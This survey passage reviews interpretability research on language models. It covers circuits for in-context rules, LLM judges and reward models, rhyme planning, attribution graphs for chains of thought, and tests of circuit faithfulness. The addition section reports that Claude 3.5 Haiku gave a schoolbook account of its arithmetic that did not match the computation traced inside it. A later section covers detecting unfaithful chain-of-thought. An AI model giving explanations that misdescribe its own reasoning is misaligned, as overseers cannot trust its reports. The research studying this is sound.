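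Wessel then copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with none, which contained only the two words to be completed. The abstraction heads act on the third word of each example, so there was nowhere to copy their activations. Copying seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of 208 heads in the model, gave these results:

| Activations copied into the prompt | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
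|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8% |
| Retrieval heads only | 18% | 43% |
| Induction and retrieval heads | 56% | 73% |
| The same number of random heads | below 1% | 9% |

The model gave different answers for the same two words depending on which rule the copied activations came from. The donor prompts ended with the same two words, so the retrieval heads could have carried the answer itself, but they account for only part of the improvement. Copying induction-head activations from a donor prompt with entirely different words still raised accuracy on ABA to 23%, compared with 31% when the words matched. Copying activations from both groups of heads also worked in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, raising accuracy from under 3% to between 44% and 85%.

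In another experiment, Wessel combined the average outputs of the important heads into one vector for each rule and added it to the residual stream. This raised accuracy on ABA without examples to 86%. With the retrieval heads switched off, accuracy reached only 13%, so the vector depends on later heads that could already use it.

Without examples, the model has low accuracy because two words alone don't indicate which rule applies. The copied activations supply that information, and the experiments show that the later stages can use it without any examples in the prompt. They don't show that the model would run the whole circuit on its own. Although the circuit was present at zero examples, Wessel had to identify the heads using prompts that contained examples, so the discovery was not zero-shot.

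## What computes the score when a model grades a text?

The circuits described so far produce a name, a verb or the answer to a question. Developers also use language models to grade text, for example to compare chatbots, moderate posts or produce training data for other models. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and its verdict can depend on the required answer format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B two sentences describing a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

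The model may have judged the sentences differently each time, or it may have reached the same judgement and expressed it differently. The researchers couldn't tell which from the answers alone, so they looked for the circuits that produced the answers.

### The expected rating as a target

The experiments used Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks were to rate the grammar of a sentence (CoLA), judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and rate the similarity of two sentences (STS-B), the helpfulness of a chatbot's response (RewardBench) and the positivity of a review (Yelp).

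A logit difference compares two answers, but a rating scale has five. The search therefore used the expected rating, which is the sum of each rating times its probability:

E = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)

| Prompt | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sentence | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 3.70 |
| Bad sentence | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.76 |

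In this invented example, the circuit has to explain a gap of 1.94. The expected rating E also reflects small shifts in probability. Moving 0.05 of the probability from 4 to 5 in the top row would raise E to 3.75, although 4 would still be the most likely rating. E loses some information, because a rating of 3 with probability 1 and an even split between 1 and 5 both give E = 3.

The prompts came in what the researchers call minimal pairs. Both prompts in a pair have the same template and number of tokens, but their texts have opposite labels, such as five stars and one star for reviews. The texts can differ in every word, so the circuit covers whatever separates a very good review from a very bad one. It may not cover how the model distinguishes a 3 from a 4.

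### Edges between token positions

To judge whether two sentences match, a model must bring together information from different places in the prompt. Basic edge attribution patching gives an edge one score for the whole text. Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position and also scores edges that lead from one position to another:

same position: m · (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

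from position i to position j: m · A(j,i) · (V_clean(i) − V_corrupted(i)) · ∇Z(j)

In the first formula, S is the sending component's output and ∇R is the gradient of the expected rating with respect to the receiver's input. In the second, V is an attention head's value vector at position i, Z is the head's output at position j, and A is the attention weight from j to i. Suppose the change in a word's value vector would raise the expected rating by 0.6 if the head attended only to that word. If the head's attention weight on the word is 0.5, the edge scores 0.3. This score measures what the head carries between positions, but not the effect of a change in where it attends.

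The factor m is 1 if the clean prompt has the higher expected rating and −1 if it has the lower. The clean text is better in half the pairs and worse in the rest, so without m, an edge that carries information about quality could score 0.3 on the first half and −0.3 on the second, which would average to zero.

Feldhus and colleagues tested the circuits by starting from the corrupted run and giving the highest-ranked edges their clean values. They measured how much of the gap in expected rating this recovered, using the per-prompt faithfulness score of the MIB benchmark and taking the median over pairs. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer of these edges recovered nearly all of the gap, while random edges recovered almost none. For scale, Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on the grammar task.

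The method failed on Gemma 3 12B for RewardBench and Yelp, where recovery stayed near zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, recovery rose slowly for MNLI, and for Yelp it peaked at about 0.40 and then fell.

In Gemma 3 27B, restoring five edges was enough for RewardBench. These edges are in deep layers, and their restored values come from the full model's clean run, so they can carry a judgement of helpfulness that the rest of the model has already made. The test is good evidence that the judgement passes through a few edges, but weaker evidence about how the model forms it.

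The choice of edges also depends on the data and the method. Circuits found on two halves of the same data had an edge overlap of 22–78%, compared with less than 7% by chance. In a comparison on ten pairs, PEAP's circuits had an edge overlap of only 2–3% with ACDC's, though this was also above chance.

### A shared evaluator and separate outputs

For each task, the researchers also traced a circuit for a version in which the model gives a label, such as "Yes" or "No", instead of a rating. They call the part common to both circuits the Latent Evaluator, and the parts found in only one the Task Formatters. They hypothesize that the evaluator computes a judgement and a formatter turns it into the kind of answer requested. If so, conflicts between the model's rating and its label arise in the formatters.

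In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for different tasks shared about half or more of their components. On the grammar task, three of the 17 attention heads were in the circuits for both ratings and labels, nine were only in the rating circuit, and five were only in the label circuit. The three shared heads are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of the network, while eight of the nine rating heads are in layers 6 to 26. This order doesn't fit the idea that the model evaluates first and formats second. According to the appendix, the shared heads are distinguished by how they route information, not by their depth.

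Steering gives better evidence of a common signal. The researchers took the average difference between activations for high and low ratings on the grammar task, and added twice that difference while the model rated whether one sentence followed from another. The average expected rating rose from between 2.7 and 3.4 to at least 4.9 in four models, and from 3.27 to 4.21 in Gemma 3 12B, where random vectors of the same length lowered the ratings. However, a vector from the yes/no version of the similarity task didn't reliably raise ratings on the same task, and in two models it lowered them. If the judgement signal were independent of format, it should have transferred more easily within one task than between two.

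### Does removing the evaluator spare other abilities?

The model might need the shared evaluator for every task, not just grading. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues set the evaluator's components to zero and tested the model's knowledge. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of components of the same types, drawn at random from the rest of the network. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after zeroing the evaluator, with the average for random zeroing in brackets.

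| Model | Removed | Clinical knowledge | True or false claims | Completing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 → 48 (20.3) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) | 44.7 → 4.7 (3.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 76 → 47 (22.3) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) | 62.7 → 5.7 (11.5) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 → 18 (55.7) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) | 60.3 → 49.7 (62.9) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLPs | 88 → 85 (63.0) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) | 62.3 → 54.0 (53.9) |
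| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLPs | 79 → 82 (80.0) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) | 59.3 → 46.3 (62.3) |

The paper calls the evaluator modular in every model except Gemma 3 12B, because removing it usually did less damage than random removal on the exam and verification questions. That standard is easy to meet when random removal reduces a model to guessing, as it did in the two smallest models. Removing the evaluator still lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on clinical knowledge by 30 points and destroyed nearly all its ability to complete facts. Llama fell to chance on true or false claims. Even Gemma 3 27B lost 13 points on completing facts, while random removal didn't lower its score. The paper used only three random trials per model, and the results for Qwen2.5 14B varied widely.

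The contrast with judgement is also less direct because the researchers used different interventions. They tested knowledge by zeroing whole components, but tested judgement by replacing the activations on individual edges with values from the opposite prompt, which carry the opposite judgement. Ratings collapsed after enough replacements, but that result doesn't show how zeroing the same components would affect judgement compared with knowledge.

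### Moving a judgement between formats

The hypothesis predicts that a judgement formed in one format will work in the other. The test copied the evaluator's activations, recorded while the model gave a high rating, into a prompt that asked for a label and would normally have received a negative one. The table shows how often the answer changed to the positive label. Asterisks mark results from 26 or fewer pairs.

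| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
| MNLI | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| STS-B | 100% | 5.1% | no result | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Yelp | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

Qwen2.5 7B behaved as predicted. It never answered "5" to a yes/no question, so its later layers must have converted the copied signal into the new format. In the other four models, most transfers failed. Several transfers failed on tasks with only two labels, while Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on MNLI, which has three. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that MNLI is difficult because three labels compete for the probability, but this does not seem to fully explain the failures.

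They attribute the failures to formatters that reject the copied pattern, but acknowledge that the pattern may be specific to the rating format. If it is, there is no common judgement for the formatters to distort. The reverse experiment, from labels to ratings, does little to settle whether there is one. The expected rating rose for most pairs in 17 of 24 combinations, but in all but two combinations the answer reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. In Qwen2.5 7B, copying a positive grammar label lowered the average expected rating from 2.29 to 1.65. The claim that the judgement is stable and the output stage is fragile is therefore well supported in one direction for one model, and remains a hypothesis for the others.

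### Summary quality in a judge's features

A judge's activations may also contain information that is not reflected in its score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B score 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The reported score was the expected rating, rounded to a whole number. They ran the layer 53 activations at the last prompt token through existing SAEs and selected the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries experts had rated high or low. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion.

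They then trained a probe on 1,280 of the summaries and tested it on the other 320. The probe is a simple model that predicts the expert rating from these features. Agreement with the experts is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Criterion | Gemma, reported score | Gemma, probe | Qwen, reported score | Qwen, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
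| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better in seven of eight comparisons, though its margins on relevance are small enough to be sampling noise. The striking result for fluency is partly due to the experts and the judges using the scale differently. Experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, while the judges usually gave lower scores, even though they tended to rank better summaries higher. The prompt told the judges to look for capitalisation errors, and the summaries were all in lower case.

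The probe also had the advantage of learning from expert ratings, which the judge did not. When Haldar and colleagues trained another model on the same ratings, with only the judge's probabilities for the five scores as input, agreement on fluency reached 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen. Most of the gap therefore came from how the judge's output was converted into a score. The remaining difference of about 0.2 is better evidence than the full gap that the activations held information missing from those probabilities.

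The features explain little about how the judges work. Probes on the full activations did about as well, and the published labels of Gemma's selected features mostly concern numbers, code and other topics unrelated to summary quality. A person applying SHIFT to this judge would have little basis for deciding which features to remove. The study also doesn't trace connections between features, so it describes what is present at one point in the network rather than a circuit.

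### Information that is present but perhaps not used

Suppose a judge model's activations contain one number that tracks an answer's length and another that tracks its accuracy, but the verdict depends only on length. A probe trained on human ratings will find the accuracy number and predict the ratings well, even though changing that number would not change the verdict. Haldar and colleagues call their own evidence correlational for this reason.

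*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that someone can read information from a model's activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its verdict. Changing the verdict by intervening on activations doesn't establish that the model used the information, since the intervention may push activations to values they never take in ordinary runs. The study supports the first two claims but doesn't settle the third.

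On a benchmark built so that the better-looking of two answers is the worse one, 50 judge models agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time on average. Probes on their activations reached 84.6%, which fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. The researchers also intervened on the activations of 41 judges. Disabling selected attention heads reduced the bias towards an answer's position by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction that represented length eliminated the length bias but did not improve agreement with the human labels, even though probes could read information about the better answer from the activations.

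Direct logit attribution can misrank the components of a judge's circuit because it counts only what each component writes straight to the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared its rankings with the effect of removing each component and found a correlation of only 0.31, because 82% of the biased effect passed through other components. PEAP estimates indirect effects, but it relies on gradients, so its rankings need checking by ablation too.

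Reading the activations helped much less when judges scored one answer at a time. On two datasets with 80 human scores each, probes did no better overall than the judges' own scores. Haldar and colleagues did find an advantage in this setting, but they used far more training data and different criteria, so the advantage may not carry over to other grading tasks.

### Reward models

A reward model is a judge built for training other models. It replaces the scores for every vocabulary token with a single number, so it has no answer format to choose. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library that adapts circuit methods to this design. The final layer computes the reward from the last activation vector h and a learned weight vector w:

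reward = w · h + constant

Because h is the sum of the components' outputs, the reward splits into their contributions, just as a logit does. The library measures these contributions, patches activations between preferred and rejected responses, and identifies the SAE features that point along w. Its developers tried it on two reward models, with about 695 pairs of responses each. The warning about direct contributions also applies here. In five reward models, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of only 0.32 between direct attribution and the effect of removal.

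Other researchers use sparse features to change or build reward models without tracing a full circuit. *SteerRM* (2026) compares responses written in different formats, finds the SAE features that respond to the formatting, and suppresses them when the reward model runs, without retraining it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an SAE into the reward model so that researchers can trace each score to a few features. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small preference model on selected features of Gemma 2 9B. Four of its top ten features for truthfulness have labels related to judging whether statements are correct. In the last two designs, the score depends on the chosen features by construction, which makes the new model easier to inspect but doesn't show how an ordinary reward model computes its score.

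## Can circuits explain text that unfolds over many tokens?

A language model can give a one-word answer in a single run, but a paragraph takes hundreds of runs. After each run, a program picks a token and adds it to the input for the next run. Most circuit methods explain the choice of only one token. An attribution graph, for example, traces the candidates for one token back to the tokens already in the text. In the graph, any tokens that the model wrote earlier are fixed inputs, like the tokens of the prompt.

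Suppose a model summarises a company report and writes "Profits fell by 12%", then mentions "the 12% fall" two sentences later. The graph for the second "12" may trace it mainly to the first "12", which needs another graph to explain it. At one graph per token, explaining a 300-token answer would take 300 graphs.

A graph also cannot explain which token is sampled. If a model gives "First" a probability of 55% and "Okay" 45%, the graph can explain only those probabilities. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that opening tokens such as these lead to reasoning of different lengths, and that their influence outlasts the early text they produce.

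Researchers have made more progress with a narrower question: whether a model settles on a later word early and writes towards it.

### A rhyme planned a line ahead

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" suggested that the model found possible rhymes before it began the second line, rather than when it reached the last word. Features on "it" activated features for rhymes with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token. The "rabbit" features then promoted the word at the end of the line.

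The researchers also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

To find out where the choice took effect, they intervened at one token position at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from another poem. Only the intervention at the newline changed the final word. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and originally continued "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the next line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The whole line changed to suit the new ending, even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

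Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this example into a definition. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

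- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept at a later position, beyond the next token.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits it.

Being able to decode a future word from the activations meets neither condition, because the model may not use that information. A representation that causes the word to appear isn't enough either. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation may not have affected the words in between.

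Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using transcoder circuits. In their simplest task, the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80% of the time, but only the 14B model did as well with "an". The two smallest always wrote "a".

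In the 14B model, "accountant" features activated features for saying "an". Setting such planning features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in models that had failed. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default. The 4B and 8B models had planning features too, but far fewer were active when the models got "an" wrong.

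Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, by changing these planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect on "an" became much weaker, so it depended largely on features in between. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that kind of explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks, where the model must continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is" because the answer will be 1. Smaller models could work out the number and still produce "there are 1 dog".

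Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the evidence of planning was weaker. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuit did little until near the end of the second line. Then features that represent the approaching end of the line caused attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

The researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, and let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the earlier words of the steered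 line did not make the rhyme any more likely than those of the original.

Some circuits in the larger models contained features for a specific word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered with such features in simple stories, larger models built a suitable phrase around the word more often than smaller ones. Few outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context all at once. In this model family, forward planning develops before backward planning, and backward planning covers a phrase more often than a line.

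### How far the rhyme result extends

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds and added it at either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

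An effect at the newline is stronger evidence of planning than an effect at the last word of the line. The last word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that looks up the rhyme only when it needs one would respond in the same way. The newline has no sound of its own, so an effect there means the model has already moved information about the rhyme to that position.

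Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words leading up to the rhyme favour it. They took second lines the models had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and asked the models to complete what remained. In all models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. This can happen because the model planned across the whole line, or because the last few words alone favour the rhyme, as "in the" favours "night". The second possibility could explain why the result seems to conflict with the couplet results for Qwen-3.

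In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared reading the rhyme from the activations with changing it. They replaced the activations at one position, in all layers, with those from a line ending in a different rhyme. The table shows how often the next line took the new rhyme in four of their 14 models.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
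| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of every family, but only Gemma 3 27B relied on the rhyme information at that position. Patching a single layer at the newline changed the rhyme at most 63% of the time. Patching only the five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline changed it 57% of the time. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each.

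Small models seem more likely to improvise. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found no sign of planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) adapted the Haiku experiment to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, a word injected at the newline became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the injection didn't redirect the rhyme at the end.

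Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a graph, so Jacopin could have missed a plan held in other features. To check for this, Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the newline in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. Since Haiku is much larger, Jacopin takes this as limiting where the Haiku result applies rather than refuting it.

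### An addition and its explanation

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached an answer and compare its reply with a circuit. In Haiku's graph for "36+59", described earlier, the pathways for approximate size lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the last-digit pathway, a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two sum features give 95.

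When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process.

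The model also uses the last-digit feature when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. The feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number and the journal's founding date determine the year, 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

The comparison shows that a fluent explanation can misdescribe the computation behind an answer. It is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes before answering. Haiku gave its explanation after "95", so the explanation could not have contributed to that answer. If it had first written "6+9=15, carry the 1", it could have attended to those digits and used them when producing later tokens. The written carry could then be a real step towards the answer, even if the model worked out each small sum by parallel pathways. Testing this requires tracing the written steps.

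### Graphs for a chain of thought

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote while solving a problem. Their method, CRV, summarizes each graph with statistics such as the number of active features and how densely they connect. A classifier trained on these statistics predicts whether the step is wrong, so no one has to read the graphs.

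The table gives the AUROC, the probability (in per cent) that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | CRV | Best method without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The graphs therefore contain information about errors, but a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.04 on GSM8K, so what it learned was largely specific to the task. Even on arithmetic, the classifier flagged 37% of the correct steps when it caught 95% of the wrong ones.

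In one case, the graph also helped correct an error. Given (7*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer and set it to zero. The model then added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. Because the feature is close to the output, the repair confirms that the feature promoted the wrong operation but doesn't explain what activated it too soon. Zhao and colleagues consider CRV too computationally intensive for practical use.

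*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan et al., 2026) reduces computation by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. It chooses tokens that the model was uncertain about and that changed the later text when replaced. The graph for each sentence starts from the last of these tokens and includes features only at the chosen positions. The method traces 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV, which ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

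Their program then compares the sequence of graphs with a representation of the written sentences and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. It classified 69–78% of the examples correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 53–74% for a language model that judged only the text. However, the correct labels came from people who looked for signs such as steps that rationalise an answer already chosen. The program learned to reproduce those labels, which doesn't show that the graphs reveal the model's actual reasoning. The circuits are also built around one token per sentence, so they don't account for the other words.

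### Explaining a passage as a whole

An alternative is to make the whole passage the target. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the log probability of a span of K tokens, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(span) = log P(y₁ | prompt) + log P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … + log P(y_K | prompt, y₁, …, y_K₋₁)

The computation required grows roughly in proportion to K. The sum also combines tokens chosen for different reasons, since choosing "12" in a summary depends on the report and choosing "the" depends mostly on grammar. A longer target can still be useful. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) selected features in Qwen3-4B by their influence on a continuation. Steering with features chosen for the full continuation shifted the continuation's logits more than steering with features chosen for its first or last token.

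Summing over tokens still doesn't solve the problem of text the model wrote earlier. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the previously generated tokens received most of the credit for an output and the source document received little. This attribution correctly explains why the next token appeared but is misleading about where the information came from.

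*Tokengeist* (2026) traces a passage in a conversation to the earlier turns it depends on, then traces those turns in the same way. Across four open models, this found 82–94% of the true sources, while tracing only once found 11–38%. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step in a chain of thought depends on the earlier ones. Both methods identify which text was influential, but not which model components used it.

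*GraphGhost* (2025) applies the staged approach to circuits. It builds an attribution graph for one token, then builds further graphs for the generated tokens the first graph leads to. This connects the circuits along a chain of thought, but it needs another graph for every generated token it reaches. The result also describes only the text the model happened to sample.

Some questions about long outputs, such as why a model refused a request, don't concern any particular token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in the activations that represents refusal, much as the circuits for ratings were traced back from an expected score. They note that there has been little work on this. An analyst would first have to find such a direction, for instance by comparing activations from refusals and ordinary answers, and check that it affects the model's behaviour.

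## Which tests show that a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour?

The usual evidence for the circuits described so far is a high behavioural faithfulness score. Such a score means that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under one kind of ablation. The intact model may still rely on other components, and some of the circuit's edges may do nothing. Researchers test for these problems separately, and a circuit can pass one test but fail another.

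| Test | What the experimenter does | What passing rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The behaviour needs something that the circuit lacks | The intact model relies on other components too |
| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and leaves the rest | The rest of the model can produce the behaviour alone | The circuit is general machinery that most tasks need |
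| Completeness | Removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model | Components outside the circuit make up for those parts | They make up for other combinations of parts |
| Minimality | Removes each part of the circuit in turn | Some parts make no difference | A different, smaller circuit works as well |
| Same-size random circuits | Scores random circuits with the same number of edges | Any circuit of that size would do | Better circuits of that size exist |
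| Held-out prompts | Scores the circuit on prompts that the search didn't use | The circuit fits only the search prompts | It fails on other wordings of the task |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right | Performance depends on information that the hypothesis calls irrelevant | The model uses even less information than the hypothesis claims |

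All seven tests involve ablation, so a pass holds only for the replacement activations in that experiment.

### Keeping the circuit or removing it

Sufficiency and necessity tests can favour different circuits when a model has backup heads. A circuit that contains a head but not its backup is sufficient but not necessary, because the backup takes over when the head is removed. A circuit with both heads passes both tests.

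Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure necessity with a score they call kill:

kill = (full model − model without the circuit) / (full model − model without any candidates)

Each term is an average logit difference, and "without" means that the components are given their activations from the altered prompt. A kill of 1 means that removing the circuit lowers the average logit difference as much as removing every component the search could have chosen.

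A circuit can reach a high kill by including parts that the model needs for everything. A second score, net, therefore subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = kill on the circuit's own task − average kill on the other tasks

The formula caps the first term at 1 and counts any improvement on another task as zero damage. If removing an addition circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on addition and an average of 0.7 on four other tasks, the net is 0.2. In Qwen3 1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net was negative on three, meaning that removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more, on average, than its own.

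The method that does best also depends on the test. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAttr, which trains a ranking of components so that the top ones can perform the task while the rest are patched. MAttr is therefore trained for sufficiency, whereas JuntaLearner usually trains for necessity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two on fifteen combinations of model and task. MAttr had higher faithfulness in eight, while JuntaLearner had higher kill in twelve and higher net in thirteen.

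A circuit can pass several tests without being compact. Khadka tested the circuits that the frozen search policy found for seven new behaviours. Removing any one of these circuits from GPT-2 small left almost none of the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00. For six of the behaviours, earlier researchers had identified the important heads, and each circuit contained all or all but one of them. But the circuits were all much larger than ACDC's for the same behaviours.

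### Missing parts and surplus parts

Wang and colleagues introduced the completeness test in their work on the IOI circuit. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the resulting logit differences. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and 3.2 in the circuit, and removing two heads lowers it to 3.0 in the full model but 0.5 in the circuit. Something outside the circuit has replaced the two heads in the full model, so the circuit is missing a backup.

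A complete circuit should match the model when any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The IOI circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so researchers can test only a sample. For their minimality test, Wang and colleagues took each head in the circuit and looked for a set of other heads whose removal made it matter. This test keeps backup heads in the circuit, because they matter once other heads are removed.

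Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed statistical tests that need no such search. Three of them are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to have the higher task score. The tolerance is between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's scores on the same prompts.
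- Minimality: every edge in the circuit matters more than a surplus edge would. To estimate the effect of surplus edges, the program adds random paths to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records the change.

They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from compiled models, described below. The induction and docstring circuits came from small trained transformers, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits came from GPT-2 small.

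| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

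The Greater-Than and IOI circuits were not minimal, since removing about half the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% from the IOI circuit left the faithfulness of each unchanged. Researchers had used both circuits as standard reference answers for judging automated methods, so a method that left out the unnecessary edges would have scored lower.

### Random circuits and new prompts

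Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their scores were not due to chance. This is a weak test, however, because a random circuit fails if it lacks even one essential edge.

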